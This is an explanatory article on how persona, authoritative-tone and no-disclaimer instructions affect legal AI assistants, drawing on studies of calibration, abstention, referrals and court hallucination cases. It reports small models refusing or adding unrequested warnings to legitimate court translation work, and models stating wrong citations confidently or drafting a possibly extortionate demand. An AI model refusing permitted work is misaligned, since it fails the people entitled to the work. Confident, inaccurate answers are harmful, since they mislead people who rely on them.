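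The drop in instruction-following may matter more for a legal product. The researchers used constraints that a program could check, such as word counts, required or forbidden keywords and a fixed closing phrase. Models broke rules about the body of the answer more often than rules about its outer format, and length didn't explain the effect. "Cite only provisions that appear in the supplied text" is also a rule about the body, so a persona might make models break it more often. This is a guess, since the researchers didn't test citation rules and they put the role in the user's message, not the system prompt. An operator can check by running the same questions with and without the persona line.

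Together, the results from Hu and colleagues and Ji and colleagues suggest that a persona changes what a model writes as well as how it sounds, and that the added material can be useful expertise or unsupported detail. Neither group measured how a lawyer persona affects statute citations.

#### Confident earlier answers

The closest evidence on confident wording itself comes from conversations. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) measured how often models abstained when given neutral evidence. If an earlier assistant turn had confidently stated a claim, Google's Gemma abstained 31.9 percentage points less often than without such a turn, and OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss abstained 6.7 points less often.

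Part of the drop in abstention may come from any earlier claim in the conversation, confident or not. Confidence also doesn't always make a model more likely to answer. When a user insisted on a claim, gpt-oss's abstention rose by 41.3 points, possibly because the model replied that it couldn't confirm what the user asked it to.

Still, the result for Gemma points to a risk for legal products, where users usually ask follow-up questions. If an assistant has told the applicant flatly that the company can keep the file, that answer will be in its context when the applicant asks, "Even after three years?" *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found that six open-weight models were up to 26% more confident in an answer they had given than in the identical answer from a user. Asking the assistant "Are you sure?" is therefore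 a poor check on an overconfident first reply.

### The doubts a tone rule can suppress

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) show in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* that models have a usable measure of their own uncertainty and act on it. A ban on expressing doubt can therefore keep useful information from the reader.

Researchers gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it assigned to its chosen answer. They then asked the same questions with an added option to abstain. That probability predicted whether GPT-4o would abstain far better than the question's difficulty or subject did. GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was about 77%, although nobody had given it a threshold. Three other models behaved broadly the same way.

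This correlation could have another cause, so the researchers also changed the model's confidence directly. In Gemma 3 27B, they compared the model's internal activity on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted the difference while it answered new ones. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when they lowered its confidence and on 7.0% when they raised it.

Pushing the model's confidence up made it answer more questions but didn't make it more knowledgeable. It answered 93% of the questions instead of 33.5%, but its accuracy on those it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. Out of every 100 questions, it got about 50 right and 43 wrong, compared with 20 right and 14 wrong when confidence was low.

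The experiment changed the model's internal activity directly, which a system prompt doesn't do, and it used trivia questions rather than legal ones. It also doesn't show that an instruction to sound authoritative raises internal confidence. The instruction may leave that confidence unchanged and only stop the model from acting on it. Either way, a model that would have abstained or hedged at 60% confidence now answers as flatly as it does at 99%, and the reader gets no sign of the lower internal confidence.

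The signal is far from perfect. When GPT-4o could abstain, its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's abstention rate on one set of questions fell from 72% to 35% when cautionary language was removed from a prompt that let it abstain. Under both prompts, models still abstained more often on questions they would have got wrong, so their doubt remained somewhat informative. The cautionary language changed how much doubt it took for a model to abstain. An authoritative tone could plausibly have the opposite effect, so that a model needs more doubt before it abstains.

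### The case for directness

Lawyers have good reason to dislike hedging, because a hedge is a claim about how likely something is to be wrong, and that claim can be false. If the assistant tells the applicant that the company "may be expected to" respond within a month, the applicant could conclude that the deadline isn't binding and fail to insist on it. In the example of 100 answers, strongly hedging every answer produced a larger calibration error than stating every answer flatly, because most of the answers were right.

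Models can also hedge or abstain for reasons unrelated to doubt. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) found that adding an "Unknown" option made models abstain on a large scale, even on questions they could answer correctly. Gani and colleagues found that a model could also pick up a hesitant style from its training examples. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version trained on long examples of reasoning. On graduate-level questions, the trained version scored lower for decisive wording (0.46, compared with 0.80 for the original) but higher on one measure of internal confidence (0.89, compared with 0.84).

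Caution also reduces the number of right answers. When Kumaran and colleagues let GPT-4o abstain, with a warning that it was "better to be safe than sorry", its wrong answers fell from 36.3% of all questions to 13.4%, but its right answers fell from 63.7% to 30.0%. The model lost about three right answers for every two wrong ones it avoided.

These are good reasons to forbid automatic hedging, and an operator can do that while still letting the model express doubt. An instruction such as "State settled points flatly, and say specifically what is doubtful about the rest" gives lawyers the directness they want. However, it relies on the model to tell settled points from doubtful ones, which the results above suggest models do only moderately well. Using a flat tone for everything also relies on the model, because it is safe only if the model is nearly always right.

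### The deadline and the exception

The rejected applicant's case contains both settled and doubtful points, and the doubts have different sources.

| Point | What is in doubt | Suitable wording |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for a response, Article 12(3) GDPR | Nothing | "The company must respond within one month." |
| Whether the company still needs the file, Article 17(3)(e) GDPR | How the rule applies to the facts | "This is arguable, and depends on whether you can still bring a claim." |
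| The letter "(e)", if retrieval cut off the text | Whether the model has the right reference | "I could not confirm the point number." |

The deadline can be extended under fixed conditions, so the model can state the extension flatly too. A hedge such as "typically within a month" would make a binding rule sound like common practice.

The exception is harder because internal confidence measures how stable the model's answer is, which doesn't show whether the law is settled. A model might conclude in all 20 attempts that the company can keep the file, which would count as complete confidence under Liu and colleagues' method. Two competent lawyers could still disagree about whether year-old interview notes are necessary to defend against a claim. An operator therefore can't fix the applicant's answer just by having the model hedge when its confidence is low.

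Nor does an arguable point require a timid tone. A senior lawyer would tell the applicant with complete authority that the answer is open and explain what it turns on:

> The company must tell you within one month what it has done about your request, or explain within that month why it needs up to two more months. It can keep documents it needs to defend a discrimination claim, but not the whole file by default. It is arguable whether it still needs your documents. Its case for keeping them is weak if your time to bring a claim has run out, and stronger if you have already complained of discrimination.

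## What a no-disclaimer rule removes

An assistant can tell the rejected applicant "this is arguable" and still sound like a senior lawyer. But if the system prompt also bans disclaimers, the model may leave that sentence out. The effect of the ban depends on how broadly the model interprets "disclaimer".

### Five sentences the rule might cover

Suppose the applicant lives in Germany, received the rejection on 14 November 2026, and wants to know whether the company must delete the file and how long they have to claim discrimination. A careful answer could add the following five sentences to its statement of the law.

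| Kind | Sentence in the answer | What the applicant loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| General disclaimer | "This answer is for general information and is not legal advice." | A reminder of the product's status |
| Uncertainty statement | "My copy of Article 17 GDPR breaks off after paragraph 1, so check the letter in 17(3)(e) before you quote it." | The one citation that needs checking |
| Limit of date or jurisdiction | "This is the position in Germany as of 5 December 2026." | The conditions under which the answer is true |
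| Referral before a deadline | "If you might claim discrimination, see an employment lawyer before 14 January, when your two months run out." | The date, and perhaps the claim |
| Abstention | "I can't say whether a collective agreement changes that deadline, because I don't have the one for your industry." | The knowledge that a question is still open |

A model could take "Do not add disclaimers" to forbid only the first sentence. The applicant then loses very little, particularly if the same notice is on the screen. But all five sentences qualify the answer in some way, so a model could also take the rule to forbid all of them. The applicant would get something like this:

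> The company may keep only the documents it needs to defend against a discrimination claim (Article 17(3)(e) GDPR). You have two months from the rejection to make that claim.

Both statements may well be correct, but the applicant can't tell that the model never saw paragraph 3, that the two-month period is a German rule, or that a collective agreement might set a different one. The missing abstention is the most harmful omission, because without it the two-month period looks like the complete rule.

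Some readings fall in between. The three-line system prompt that produced the applicant's first answer also told the model not to suggest a lawyer. That instruction expressly removes the referral but leaves open whether the other three sentences should be removed too.

Researchers who count disclaimers don't agree on what the word means either. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) counted explicit statements that the model is not a medical professional and deliberately excluded advice to see a doctor. *WildSEEK* (2026), a benchmark for information-seeking, groups disclaimers and professional referrals under one heading in its scoring rules. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026) used the word for warnings about disturbing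 content, which are not among the five sentences above. None of these papers tested how a model interprets a ban on disclaimers, so an operator who writes one can't be sure which sentences the model will leave out.

### The case for the rule

The argument for banning disclaimers has three premises:

1. A general disclaimer carries no information about the particular answer.
2. Readers skip it.
3. It gets in the way of professional work.

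If all three hold, the operator loses nothing by telling the model to leave disclaimers out.

#### Does it say anything about the answer?

A sentence helps a reader judge an answer only if it appears more often with wrong answers than with right ones, or the other way round. In terms of odds:

odds of error after reading the sentence = odds before × (share of wrong answers that have the sentence ÷ share of right answers that have it)

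If every answer carries the disclaimer, both shares are 100%, the ratio is 1 and the reader learns nothing. An uncertainty statement can be much more informative. In an invented example, 20 of 100 citations are wrong, and an assistant flags 15 of the wrong ones and 5 of the 80 right ones. The ratio is 75% ÷ 6.25%, or 12, so a flag raises the odds of error from 1:4 to 3:1. A flagged citation is wrong 75% of the time, and an unflagged one about 6% of the time.

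The premise is slightly weaker for disclaimers that models add unprompted, because models don't add them at random. Sharma and colleagues asked models to interpret medical images and found that they added disclaimers more often for high-risk images than for low-risk ones. GPT-4 Turbo, for instance, added one to 34% of its mammogram answers overall, but to 52% of those about the most suspicious category. A reader can therefore infer something about the stakes from a disclaimer, but not whether the answer is wrong.

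Whether an answer includes a disclaimer seems to depend more on the model than on the question. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) put mental health questions to 41 models. Qwen 3.5 Plus stated that it wasn't qualified to give medical advice in 91% of its answers, while 21 of the models did so in fewer than 2%. A reader who sees the disclaimer from Qwen therefore learns little about their own question.

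A general disclaimer can still inform someone about the product as a whole. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Seventy percent thought generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, but 20% thought it rarely or never does. A warning would tell that second group something new, but a single notice at the start would probably be enough. The first premise therefore holds for a disclaimer that the operator puts on every answer.

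#### Do readers skip it?

Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, offers what looks like direct support. Fifty-two people each read about ten short texts of advice, drawn from a set of 24, and rated them on five-point scales. The texts varied in three ways:

- The subject was finance, medicine or AI-generated information.
- The disclaimer was absent, in small type at the end, in bold at the end, or in a banner at the top.
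- The text either did or didn't use persuasive phrases such as "experts recommend".

The financial disclaimer read "This is general information, not financial advice", and the medical one followed the same pattern. The AI disclaimer warned that the information "may be inaccurate or incomplete". Across 378 usable responses, average trust was 3.94 out of 5, and just over half of the ratings were 4. Participants rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them at an average of 3.40 for bold type, 3.26 for the banner and 3.23 for small type. Placement made no statistically significant difference.

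However, participants who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12. People evidently gave middling answers whether or not they saw a disclaimer, so their answers are weak evidence of whether anyone read the disclaimers. Todkar also doesn't report trust separately for texts with and without a disclaimer, so the high average is consistent with disclaimers having no effect or lowering trust from, say, 4.1 to 3.9. Trusting the texts may also have been reasonable, since they gave only harmless general information.

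Todkar also concludes from the AI texts that people overlook banners, because the banner had the lowest influence score in that group (3.11). But the score without any disclaimer was 3.12, and the difference is too small to mean anything. Todkar further concludes that a disclaimer can increase trust by making the system seem honest. This could matter for a legal product, since candour is part of what people look for in an adviser, but one participant's remark isn't enough to establish it. The participants were also mostly men with master's degrees, and none of the texts concerned law.

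A larger experiment suggests the opposite. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed 419 people 18 questions with answers from an OpenAI model. A third of the answers were true, a third contained subtle fabrications and a third glaring ones. About half the participants saw a warning with every answer that it "may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". They rated both kinds of false answer as less accurate than the other participants did, but their ratings of true answers didn't differ significantly.

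So readers do pay some attention to a standing warning, at least in a short experiment. The effect was small, though, with an effect size of 0.01 for the interaction between the warning and the truth of the answer, compared with 0.59 for how false the answer was. Two thirds of the answers were false, which made the warning far more apt than it would be in a decent legal product. Some of the errors were also easy for a suspicious reader to spot, such as a colour changed from white to neon green, but suspicion doesn't help much when an answer cites Article 17(3)(b) instead of 17(3)(e).

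*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested a persistent disclaimer and other ways of reducing reliance on a model, using LSAT questions and numerical estimates from images. According to the summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), every method reduced excessive reliance in at least some set-ups, but the methods generally didn't make the 400 participants better at telling good advice from bad. A general warning seems to affect mainly how much people trust a model overall.

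Kelley and colleagues asked respondents to mark the phrases they found helpful or unhelpful in sample notices. "AI can make mistakes" drew about 1.5 positive marks for each negative one, while "Verify the results", in the same notice, drew 4. Many respondents also wanted to know how to verify. People may not act on the phrases they like, and Google, which employs some of the researchers, has an interest in notices that don't put users off. Still, three quarters of those who answered a question about checking results said they check at least sometimes, though some do so only when a result looks suspicious.

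The second premise is only partly right. Readers do register a general disclaimer to some extent. Repetition may weaken its effect, but none of these experiments followed people over weeks of daily use.

#### Does it get in the way of professional work?

The best evidence for the third premise comes from the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, where staff use small models, run on the court's own computers, to draft translations and summaries. Criminal files describe violent and sexual offences in detail, and some models refuse the task or attach a warning in response. Wuhrmann and colleagues, one of whom works at the court, point out that staff can see such warnings as an attempt to influence how they view the case.

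The researchers took the 100 most severe passages from 648 extracts of published rulings. They built 5,200 requests to translate or summarise them in German, French, Italian and English, and tested five open-weight models. Google's Gemma 4 almost never refused, but it added a warning to 26.5% of its translations. Meta's Llama 3.3 refused 6.4% of translations and added a warning to 9.4%, and Qwen3 did neither. Because the test used the most severe passages, these rates are much higher than the court would see in routine work.

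The researchers then tried several system prompts on Llama 3.3, using 500 of the requests, half of which had previously led to a refusal or a warning. A prompt that only identified the model as an assistant at the court halved the refusals and also reduced the warnings. A longer prompt described the task, explained that disturbing material is a legitimate part of the court's work, and instructed the model to reproduce it in full "without refusing, omitting, softening, or adding warnings or disclaimers". It mainly suppressed the warnings and reduced refusals only moderately, which surprised the researchers. They ran each prompt once and caution that a larger test is needed.

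The researchers didn't measure whether the permission made translations better or worse. They did measure the effects of a separate method, which edits the model itself to remove its tendency to refuse. Refusals on the benchmark fell from 6.8% to zero and warnings from 7.9% to 5.1%. But the edited model scored 7.1 points lower on a test of truthfulness, and it complied with 55.5% of harmful requests, up from 14.5%. An operator who only changes a system prompt shouldn't expect either the full benefit or these drawbacks.

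The third premise is convincing in the court's case. A translation should contain what the original contains, and a warning about its content is an addition that somebody has to delete. The staff lose nothing without the warning, since they have the original and know the languages. But someone reading the answer to a legal question often has no original to compare it with. The court's wording would also be risky in an advice product, because a model could treat "without refusing" as ruling out abstention and "without softening" as ruling out any statement of doubt.

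The shorter prompt suggests a gentler approach, telling the model who is reading. Flathers and colleagues wrote each case in three versions, from a clinician, a caregiver and a patient, and used no system prompt, so nothing banned disclaimers. Models recommended seeing a professional in 95% of answers to caregivers and patients but in 66% of answers to clinicians, and the share of answers saying the model isn't qualified fell from 14% to 6%. A line such as "All users are practising lawyers" might give a legal operator much of the effect of a ban, though none of these studies tested it.

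### How often models still add disclaimers

The rule's practical effect also depends on what models write when nobody tells them to stop. The available measurements come mostly from medicine.

| Study | Questions and models | Sentence counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Medical, one model from 2022 | "Not a medical professional" | 26.3% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Medical, models from 2025 | "Not a medical professional" | 0.97% |
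| Flathers and colleagues | Mental health, 41 models | "Not qualified to give medical advice" | 11% |
| Flathers and colleagues | Mental health, 41 models | Advice to consult a professional | 85% |

Sharma and colleagues asked each model 500 medical questions, three times each. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell every year, to 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for those from 2024, and then almost zero. The starting figure is less reliable because it comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2022. The decline also varied between models, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash still added a disclaimer to 57.2% of its answers in 2024.

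The later figure of 11% doesn't show that disclaimers have come back, because mental health already drew far more of them than other subjects in 2022, when GPT-3.5 Turbo added one to 80.7% of such answers. Some developers' newer models do seem to include more disclaimers, though. Sharma and colleagues found none from xAI's Grok 3, whereas the later Grok 4.3 included one in more than half of its mental health answers to patients and caregivers. Flathers and colleagues saw no clear pattern across model generations.

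For law, the closest measurement is how often chatbots refer users to a lawyer or legal aid. Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, turned 65 American court cases about unlicensed legal help into three-turn conversations on matters such as deportation, foreclosure and bankruptcy. They collected 26,910 answers from 23 models released between 2023 and 2026. Of these answers, 81.0% included a referral, but only 61.5% did so firmly ("you should contact an attorney"). The rate ranged from 96.0% for a small Google model from 2024 to 38.8% for OpenAI's chat-latest.

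Escher and colleagues conclude that newer models refer people to lawyers less often, but the evidence is suggestive at best because the downward trend is not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.077). The drop within a conversation is much clearer. Between the first and second turn, the referral rate fell in 22 of the 23 models, by a median of 12.6 percentage points. A user who mentions a deadline only in a follow-up question is therefore less likely to be told to see a lawyer.

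The researchers didn't count general legal disclaimers, but they give an example of how the style has changed. A user shouts "I resign" at a manager, walks out, and asks whether that counts. GPT-3.5 Turbo, in 2023, began with "I am not a lawyer". GPT-5.5, in 2026, began with "Assuming you're in California". The newer model's opening is far more useful to a user in Texas, who can see that the answer may not apply there. One pair of answers proves little, but it shows why the wording of a ban matters. If a model seldom writes general disclaimers anyway, banning only those changes almost nothing, and a ban that the model interprets more broadly will mostly remove other kinds of sentence, such as stated assumptions and referrals. In the mental health answers, referrals were nearly eight times as common as statements that the model isn't qualified.

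### Where the argument stops

The main objection to the rule is that operators usually write it to cover disclaimers of any kind, though its premises are only about general disclaimers. Even if all three premises were entirely true, they would justify removing only the first of the applicant's five sentences. Removing the other four requires separate arguments, and the evidence for doing so is much weaker.

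Uncertainty statements give readers information that a general disclaimer lacks, if they are attached to the right claims. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with 210 people. Participants read exchanges in which a person told an AI model which puzzle piece to place, and then judged whether the model had placed the right one. With the model's ordinary messages, they accepted 78% of wrong placements and couldn't distinguish them from right ones. When the messages described the piece precisely and expressed doubt only about wrong placements, participants accepted 36% of wrong placements and 74% of right ones.

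The researchers knew which placements were wrong when they added the doubt, an advantage a legal assistant doesn't have. When they placed the doubt according to the model's own uncertainty, which picked out errors only slightly better than chance, participants deferred to it without making better decisions. This supports operators who distrust hedging. It counts less against the applicant's uncertainty statement, which says that the retrieved text broke off after paragraph 1, because software can verify that even if the model judges its own doubts poorly. The citation may still be right, in which case the applicant has spent a minute checking it unnecessarily.

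A **limit of date or jurisdiction** is part of the legal claim. "You have two months" is false for many of the people who might read it, but it becomes true when written as "In Germany, you generally have two months." In the Thai social security case, the date of the law decided whether a dead woman's sister received anything. The three premises give no reason to delete such a limit, and a practising lawyer would want it most.

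**Referrals** are a more mixed case. If four answers in five tell the user to see a lawyer, the advice doesn't show which questions need one. It is also pointless when the user is a lawyer. A referral is more useful when it gives a date and a reason. Escher and colleagues quote one from Claude Fable 5, which recommended that an attorney review a letter before the user sent it because "the demand letter frames your entire negotiation". The four attorneys who reviewed transcripts for the study gave examples of what can go wrong without such help. One model drafted a demand that threatened a complaint to the insurance regulator, which an attorney said "may be considered extortion". Others told homeowners how to halt a foreclosure sale without requesting the financial details needed to judge whether a delay would help. Homeowners don't know which details are missing, but a lawyer would ask for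 them.

**Abstention** replaces an answer rather than commenting on it. If the model may not say that it lacks the collective agreement, the reader can't tell whether its silence means the rule is settled, or whether its answer is a guess. Professional readers don't always notice the problem. Demir mentions filings that a federal court reviewed in October 2026, whose author admitted taking legal propositions from an AI tool on Westlaw, a commercial research service, without confirming them.

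An operator could fairly worry that allowing these sentences gives the model too many excuses, and that every answer will soon end with "laws vary from place to place". Each of the four useful sentences has an empty version: "this may contain errors", "laws change", "consult a lawyer", "I can't advise on your situation". The empty versions should be treated the same way as the general disclaimer, for the same reason. *WildSEEK*'s scoring rule makes roughly this distinction. It rewards a disclaimer that is "present, prominent, and specific" where the answer stands in for professional judgment, and rewards leaving it out where none is warranted.

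You can tell a generic disclaimer from specific advice by pasting the sentence under an unrelated answer, such as one about a parking fine. "This is not legal advice" would fit there just as well, so the applicant loses little if the model drops it. "See an employment lawyer before 14 January" would make no sense there, and an applicant who never reads it may miss the deadline.

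## How readers act on confident legal answers

A wrong item number or a missing caution does harm only if somebody relies on the answer. Several experiments have tested how readers respond to confident wording and citations, mostly with lay people and mostly on topics other than law. The main evidence from real disputes is court decisions, which capture only a small and probably unrepresentative share of the errors.

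### A model's advice compared with a lawyer's

In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) report three experiments on legal advice with 288 people. They wrote 18 short cases about British traffic, planning and property law, based on questions people had asked online. GPT-4o answered all of them, and three lawyers each answered the cases in their own field. In the first two experiments, every participant read nine answers from the model and nine from the lawyers, then rated from 1 to 9 how much they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice.

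| Experiment | People | Source shown | Model's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | No | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| First | 50 | Yes | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Second | 78 | No | 7.08 | 6.82 |

When participants didn't know the source, they were significantly more willing to act on the model's advice, but only by a quarter to half a point. When they knew the source, there was no significant difference. The label "written by an LLM" didn't seem to put anyone off, since the model's score was slightly higher with the label than without it. A notice about the author may therefore not make readers careful. In the third experiment, 110 other people told the two kinds of text apart better than chance, so lay readers could evidently notice differences between them.

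The study doesn't show that a confident tone caused the preference. The model's answers also contained hedges, and the lawyers' answers were sometimes harder to follow. When a tenant asked about a dog that the landlord had allowed verbally, the lawyer's answer discussed whether a conversation can vary a lease, while the model's discussed fairness and suggested a housing charity. Three of the model's 18 answers also opened with words such as "As a lawyer", which the researchers removed only for the third experiment.

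Readers' willingness to act on advice doesn't show that it is accurate either. In another case, a council had objected to the colour and material of a fence. The lawyer replied that a fence within certain height limits needs no planning permission, except in places such as conservation areas. The model advised complying with the council and cited section 106 of the Town and Country Planning Act 1990, which actually deals with agreements between developers and planning authorities. A reader who followed that advice might have given up a fence they were entitled to build.

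### The effect of confident wording

Other experiments varied the wording. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people 40 answers each from three older models and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The questions covered general knowledge and academic subjects, and were chosen so that the models got only 50% to 63% right.

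When participants read the models' ordinary explanations, they could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they would rate the right one higher about 60% of the time, where 50% is chance. The models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time, so it contained useful information about errors that was missing from the explanations.

The researchers then had the models write explanations that began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Participants' confidence closely matched the wording. They were also more confident when explanations were longer, although the extra length didn't help them spot errors. Length matters for legal products because expert personas tend to make answers longer.

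In *Relying on the Unreliable*, the choice of phrase had an even starker effect on whether people relied on an answer. These are some of the results from *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024):

| Opening words | Share of readers who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
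| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the percentages are multiples of four, so each is probably based on about 25 responses. The gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could therefore be chance, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be explained that way.

Expressing doubt can also improve readers' decisions. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but...", participants agreed with it less and got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer of its errors. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant. An operator who bans first-person doubt may therefore be banning the most effective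 way to express it.

Steyvers and colleagues simulated an assistant whose wording matched its internal confidence by keeping only the responses where the two agreed. Participants then judged the answers more accurately, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. Most lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a right one. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model would have been right 39% of the time. A lawyer who reads "I could not confirm the point number" can open the statute, but a lay reader may know only that something is wrong, which is a reason for the assistant to say where the answer can be found.

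### Do citations raise trust?

Citations raise readers' trust even when they are broken or invented. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed a representative sample of 4,927 American adults AI-generated search answers on nine topics, such as gun control and vaccine schedules. Participants who saw answers with reference links trusted the answers more, and were more willing to share them, than participants who saw answers without links. The effect was the same whether the links were valid or not.

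The text of the answers stayed the same, so the links alone caused the change. The effect was stronger among people without a college degree. But when the researchers looked at the nine topics separately, it was statistically significant for only three, so the effect might be smaller or larger in a legal product.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, let 303 people ask ten questions of their own. ChatGPT's answers came with zero, one or five citations, shown as bare numbers that revealed a web address when participants moved the mouse over them. Some participants saw relevant addresses, and others saw addresses taken from a different person's question. The software found the relevant addresses by searching the web after ChatGPT had finished its answer, so they weren't ChatGPT's sources.

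Citations again raised trust, and five raised it no more than one did. Unlike Li and Aral, the researchers found that random citations raised trust less than relevant ones. This is a little puzzling, since participants could tell the two apart only by moving the mouse over a number, and only a minority did. The difference must come from that minority or from chance.

Neither experiment compared "Article 17 GDPR" with "Article 17(3)(e) GDPR", so they don't show whether readers trust the more exact citation more. The result for one and five citations suggests that having any citation matters more than having many. Lawyers may react differently to an exact reference, because a colleague who gives one has usually read the provision.

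### Do readers check them?

Readers mostly don't check the citations in AI answers. Ding and colleagues recorded 1,976 answers with at least one citation, and participants checked citations in 193 of them (9.8%). Checking meant only moving the mouse over a number, which is far less work than reading a statute. Still, 83 of the 197 people who saw citations checked at least one. This fits the American survey in which three quarters of respondents said they check AI answers at least sometimes, since people can do that and still leave most citations unchecked.

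At that rate, about nine in ten answers with a wrong citation would go unnoticed, unless readers checked the right ones. Results from Steyvers and colleagues suggest that readers would be only slightly better than chance at choosing which answers to check. But the participants had nothing at stake, and someone about to sue a former employer would probably take more care.

Participants who checked a citation also trusted the answer less, but the experiment can't show whether checking lowered their trust or whether they checked the answers they already doubted. In Li and Aral, participants clicked more and spent more time on answers with links, which gives some support to operators who hope that citations will encourage verification. But the extra effort didn't lead participants to trust the broken links any less.

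Marking doubtful passages may not lead readers to check the source. Li and Aral coloured parts of some answers orange where the AI's confidence was low and green where it was high. The colours reduced trust, even when green passages appeared alongside orange ones, and participants clicked less and spent less time evaluating the answers. Some may have given up on the coloured answers. But a colour doesn't explain what is doubtful, so this result is weaker evidence about the effect of a sentence such as "my copy breaks off after paragraph 1".

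### Errors that reached the courts

*AI Hallucination Cases*, a database that the Paris researcher Damien Charlotin began in April 2025, is the best-known record of what happens when nobody checks AI's legal answers. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, and some in which the use of AI was unconfirmed.

The database listed 1,455 matters on 17 May 2026 and 2,203 by 19 October, 1,264 of them from 2026. The total had reached 2,334 by 23 November, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) described an "explosion" in 2025, but the quarterly figures have since started to fall. Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth.

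Some of the decline may disappear as Charlotin adds older decisions. The first three quarters now contain 1,273 cases, more than the database listed for the whole year up to 19 October. But at its current pace the fourth quarter would end with about 200 cases, and it would take a very large number of late additions to close that gap.

Charlotin mainly credits better models, which fits the results of the Thai benchmark. Falling AI use is an unlikely explanation, because *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Lawyers may also have become more careful, or judges may have tired of writing about the problem.

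Citing a real authority for something it doesn't support is harder to eliminate. Demir reports that 933 of the 2,203 matters, or 42%, involved this error. The true share is probably higher, because it is harder to catch than an invented case.

#### Lawyers who relied on the answer

In November 2026, the Guardian reported that a senior prosecutor for the Crown Prosecution Service had cited a non-existent precedent to the High Court in London. Two judges called the explanation "unsatisfactory". *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes the newspaper's account, according to which the reference apparently came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. If so, the prosecutor may have relied on a short, confident answer above the search results without setting out to use a legal assistant.

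The New York appeal *LeTennier* shows how little a high accuracy rate helps. The papers contained 23 fake citations, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*. The lawyer cited many of the fake cases after learning of the problem, and told the court at the hearing that 90% of the citations were accurate. If that was right, there were about 230 citations, and a reader would have had to look up nearly all of them to be sure of finding the 23 fakes. The court was not persuaded and imposed a $5,000 sanction for the misconduct.

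Checking an answer with the source that gave it makes things worse. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made AI-invented case law famous, two New York lawyers stood by at least six fake decisions when the court questioned them. They then submitted what looked like copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2026, Masnick reported that lawyers for an American campaign group had filed a corrected brief containing more fake cases.

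A false legal claim can also stay in a brief after its citation is removed. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who deleted invented quotation marks from a brief but kept the false statements of law. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case, lawyers removed fake cases but left the legal claims in place. The court called this a coverup, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. These lawyers treated only the citation as a mistake, although the claim it supported was also wrong.

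#### People without a lawyer

One of the earliest cases in the database concerns a man who represented himself in a criminal appeal in Western Australia. He wanted the court to transfer the proceedings to another Australian state and cited authorities to show that it could. In May 2023, the Court of Appeal found that the authorities "do not exist" and that it had no power to order the transfer. It thought he might have had help with his later submissions, perhaps from a program like ChatGPT. The judges dismissed the appeal because none of its grounds had merit, but imposed no penalty.

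The invented authorities may not have changed the result, since he seems to have had a weak case anyway. But they let him build an argument on a power the court didn't have, and he had no lawyer to tell him so before the hearing. A month later, a self-represented person in Maine received a heavier penalty. The court dismissed their complaint against a mortgage company over two fabricated cases and a misrepresented document, and ordered them to pay the other side's legal costs.

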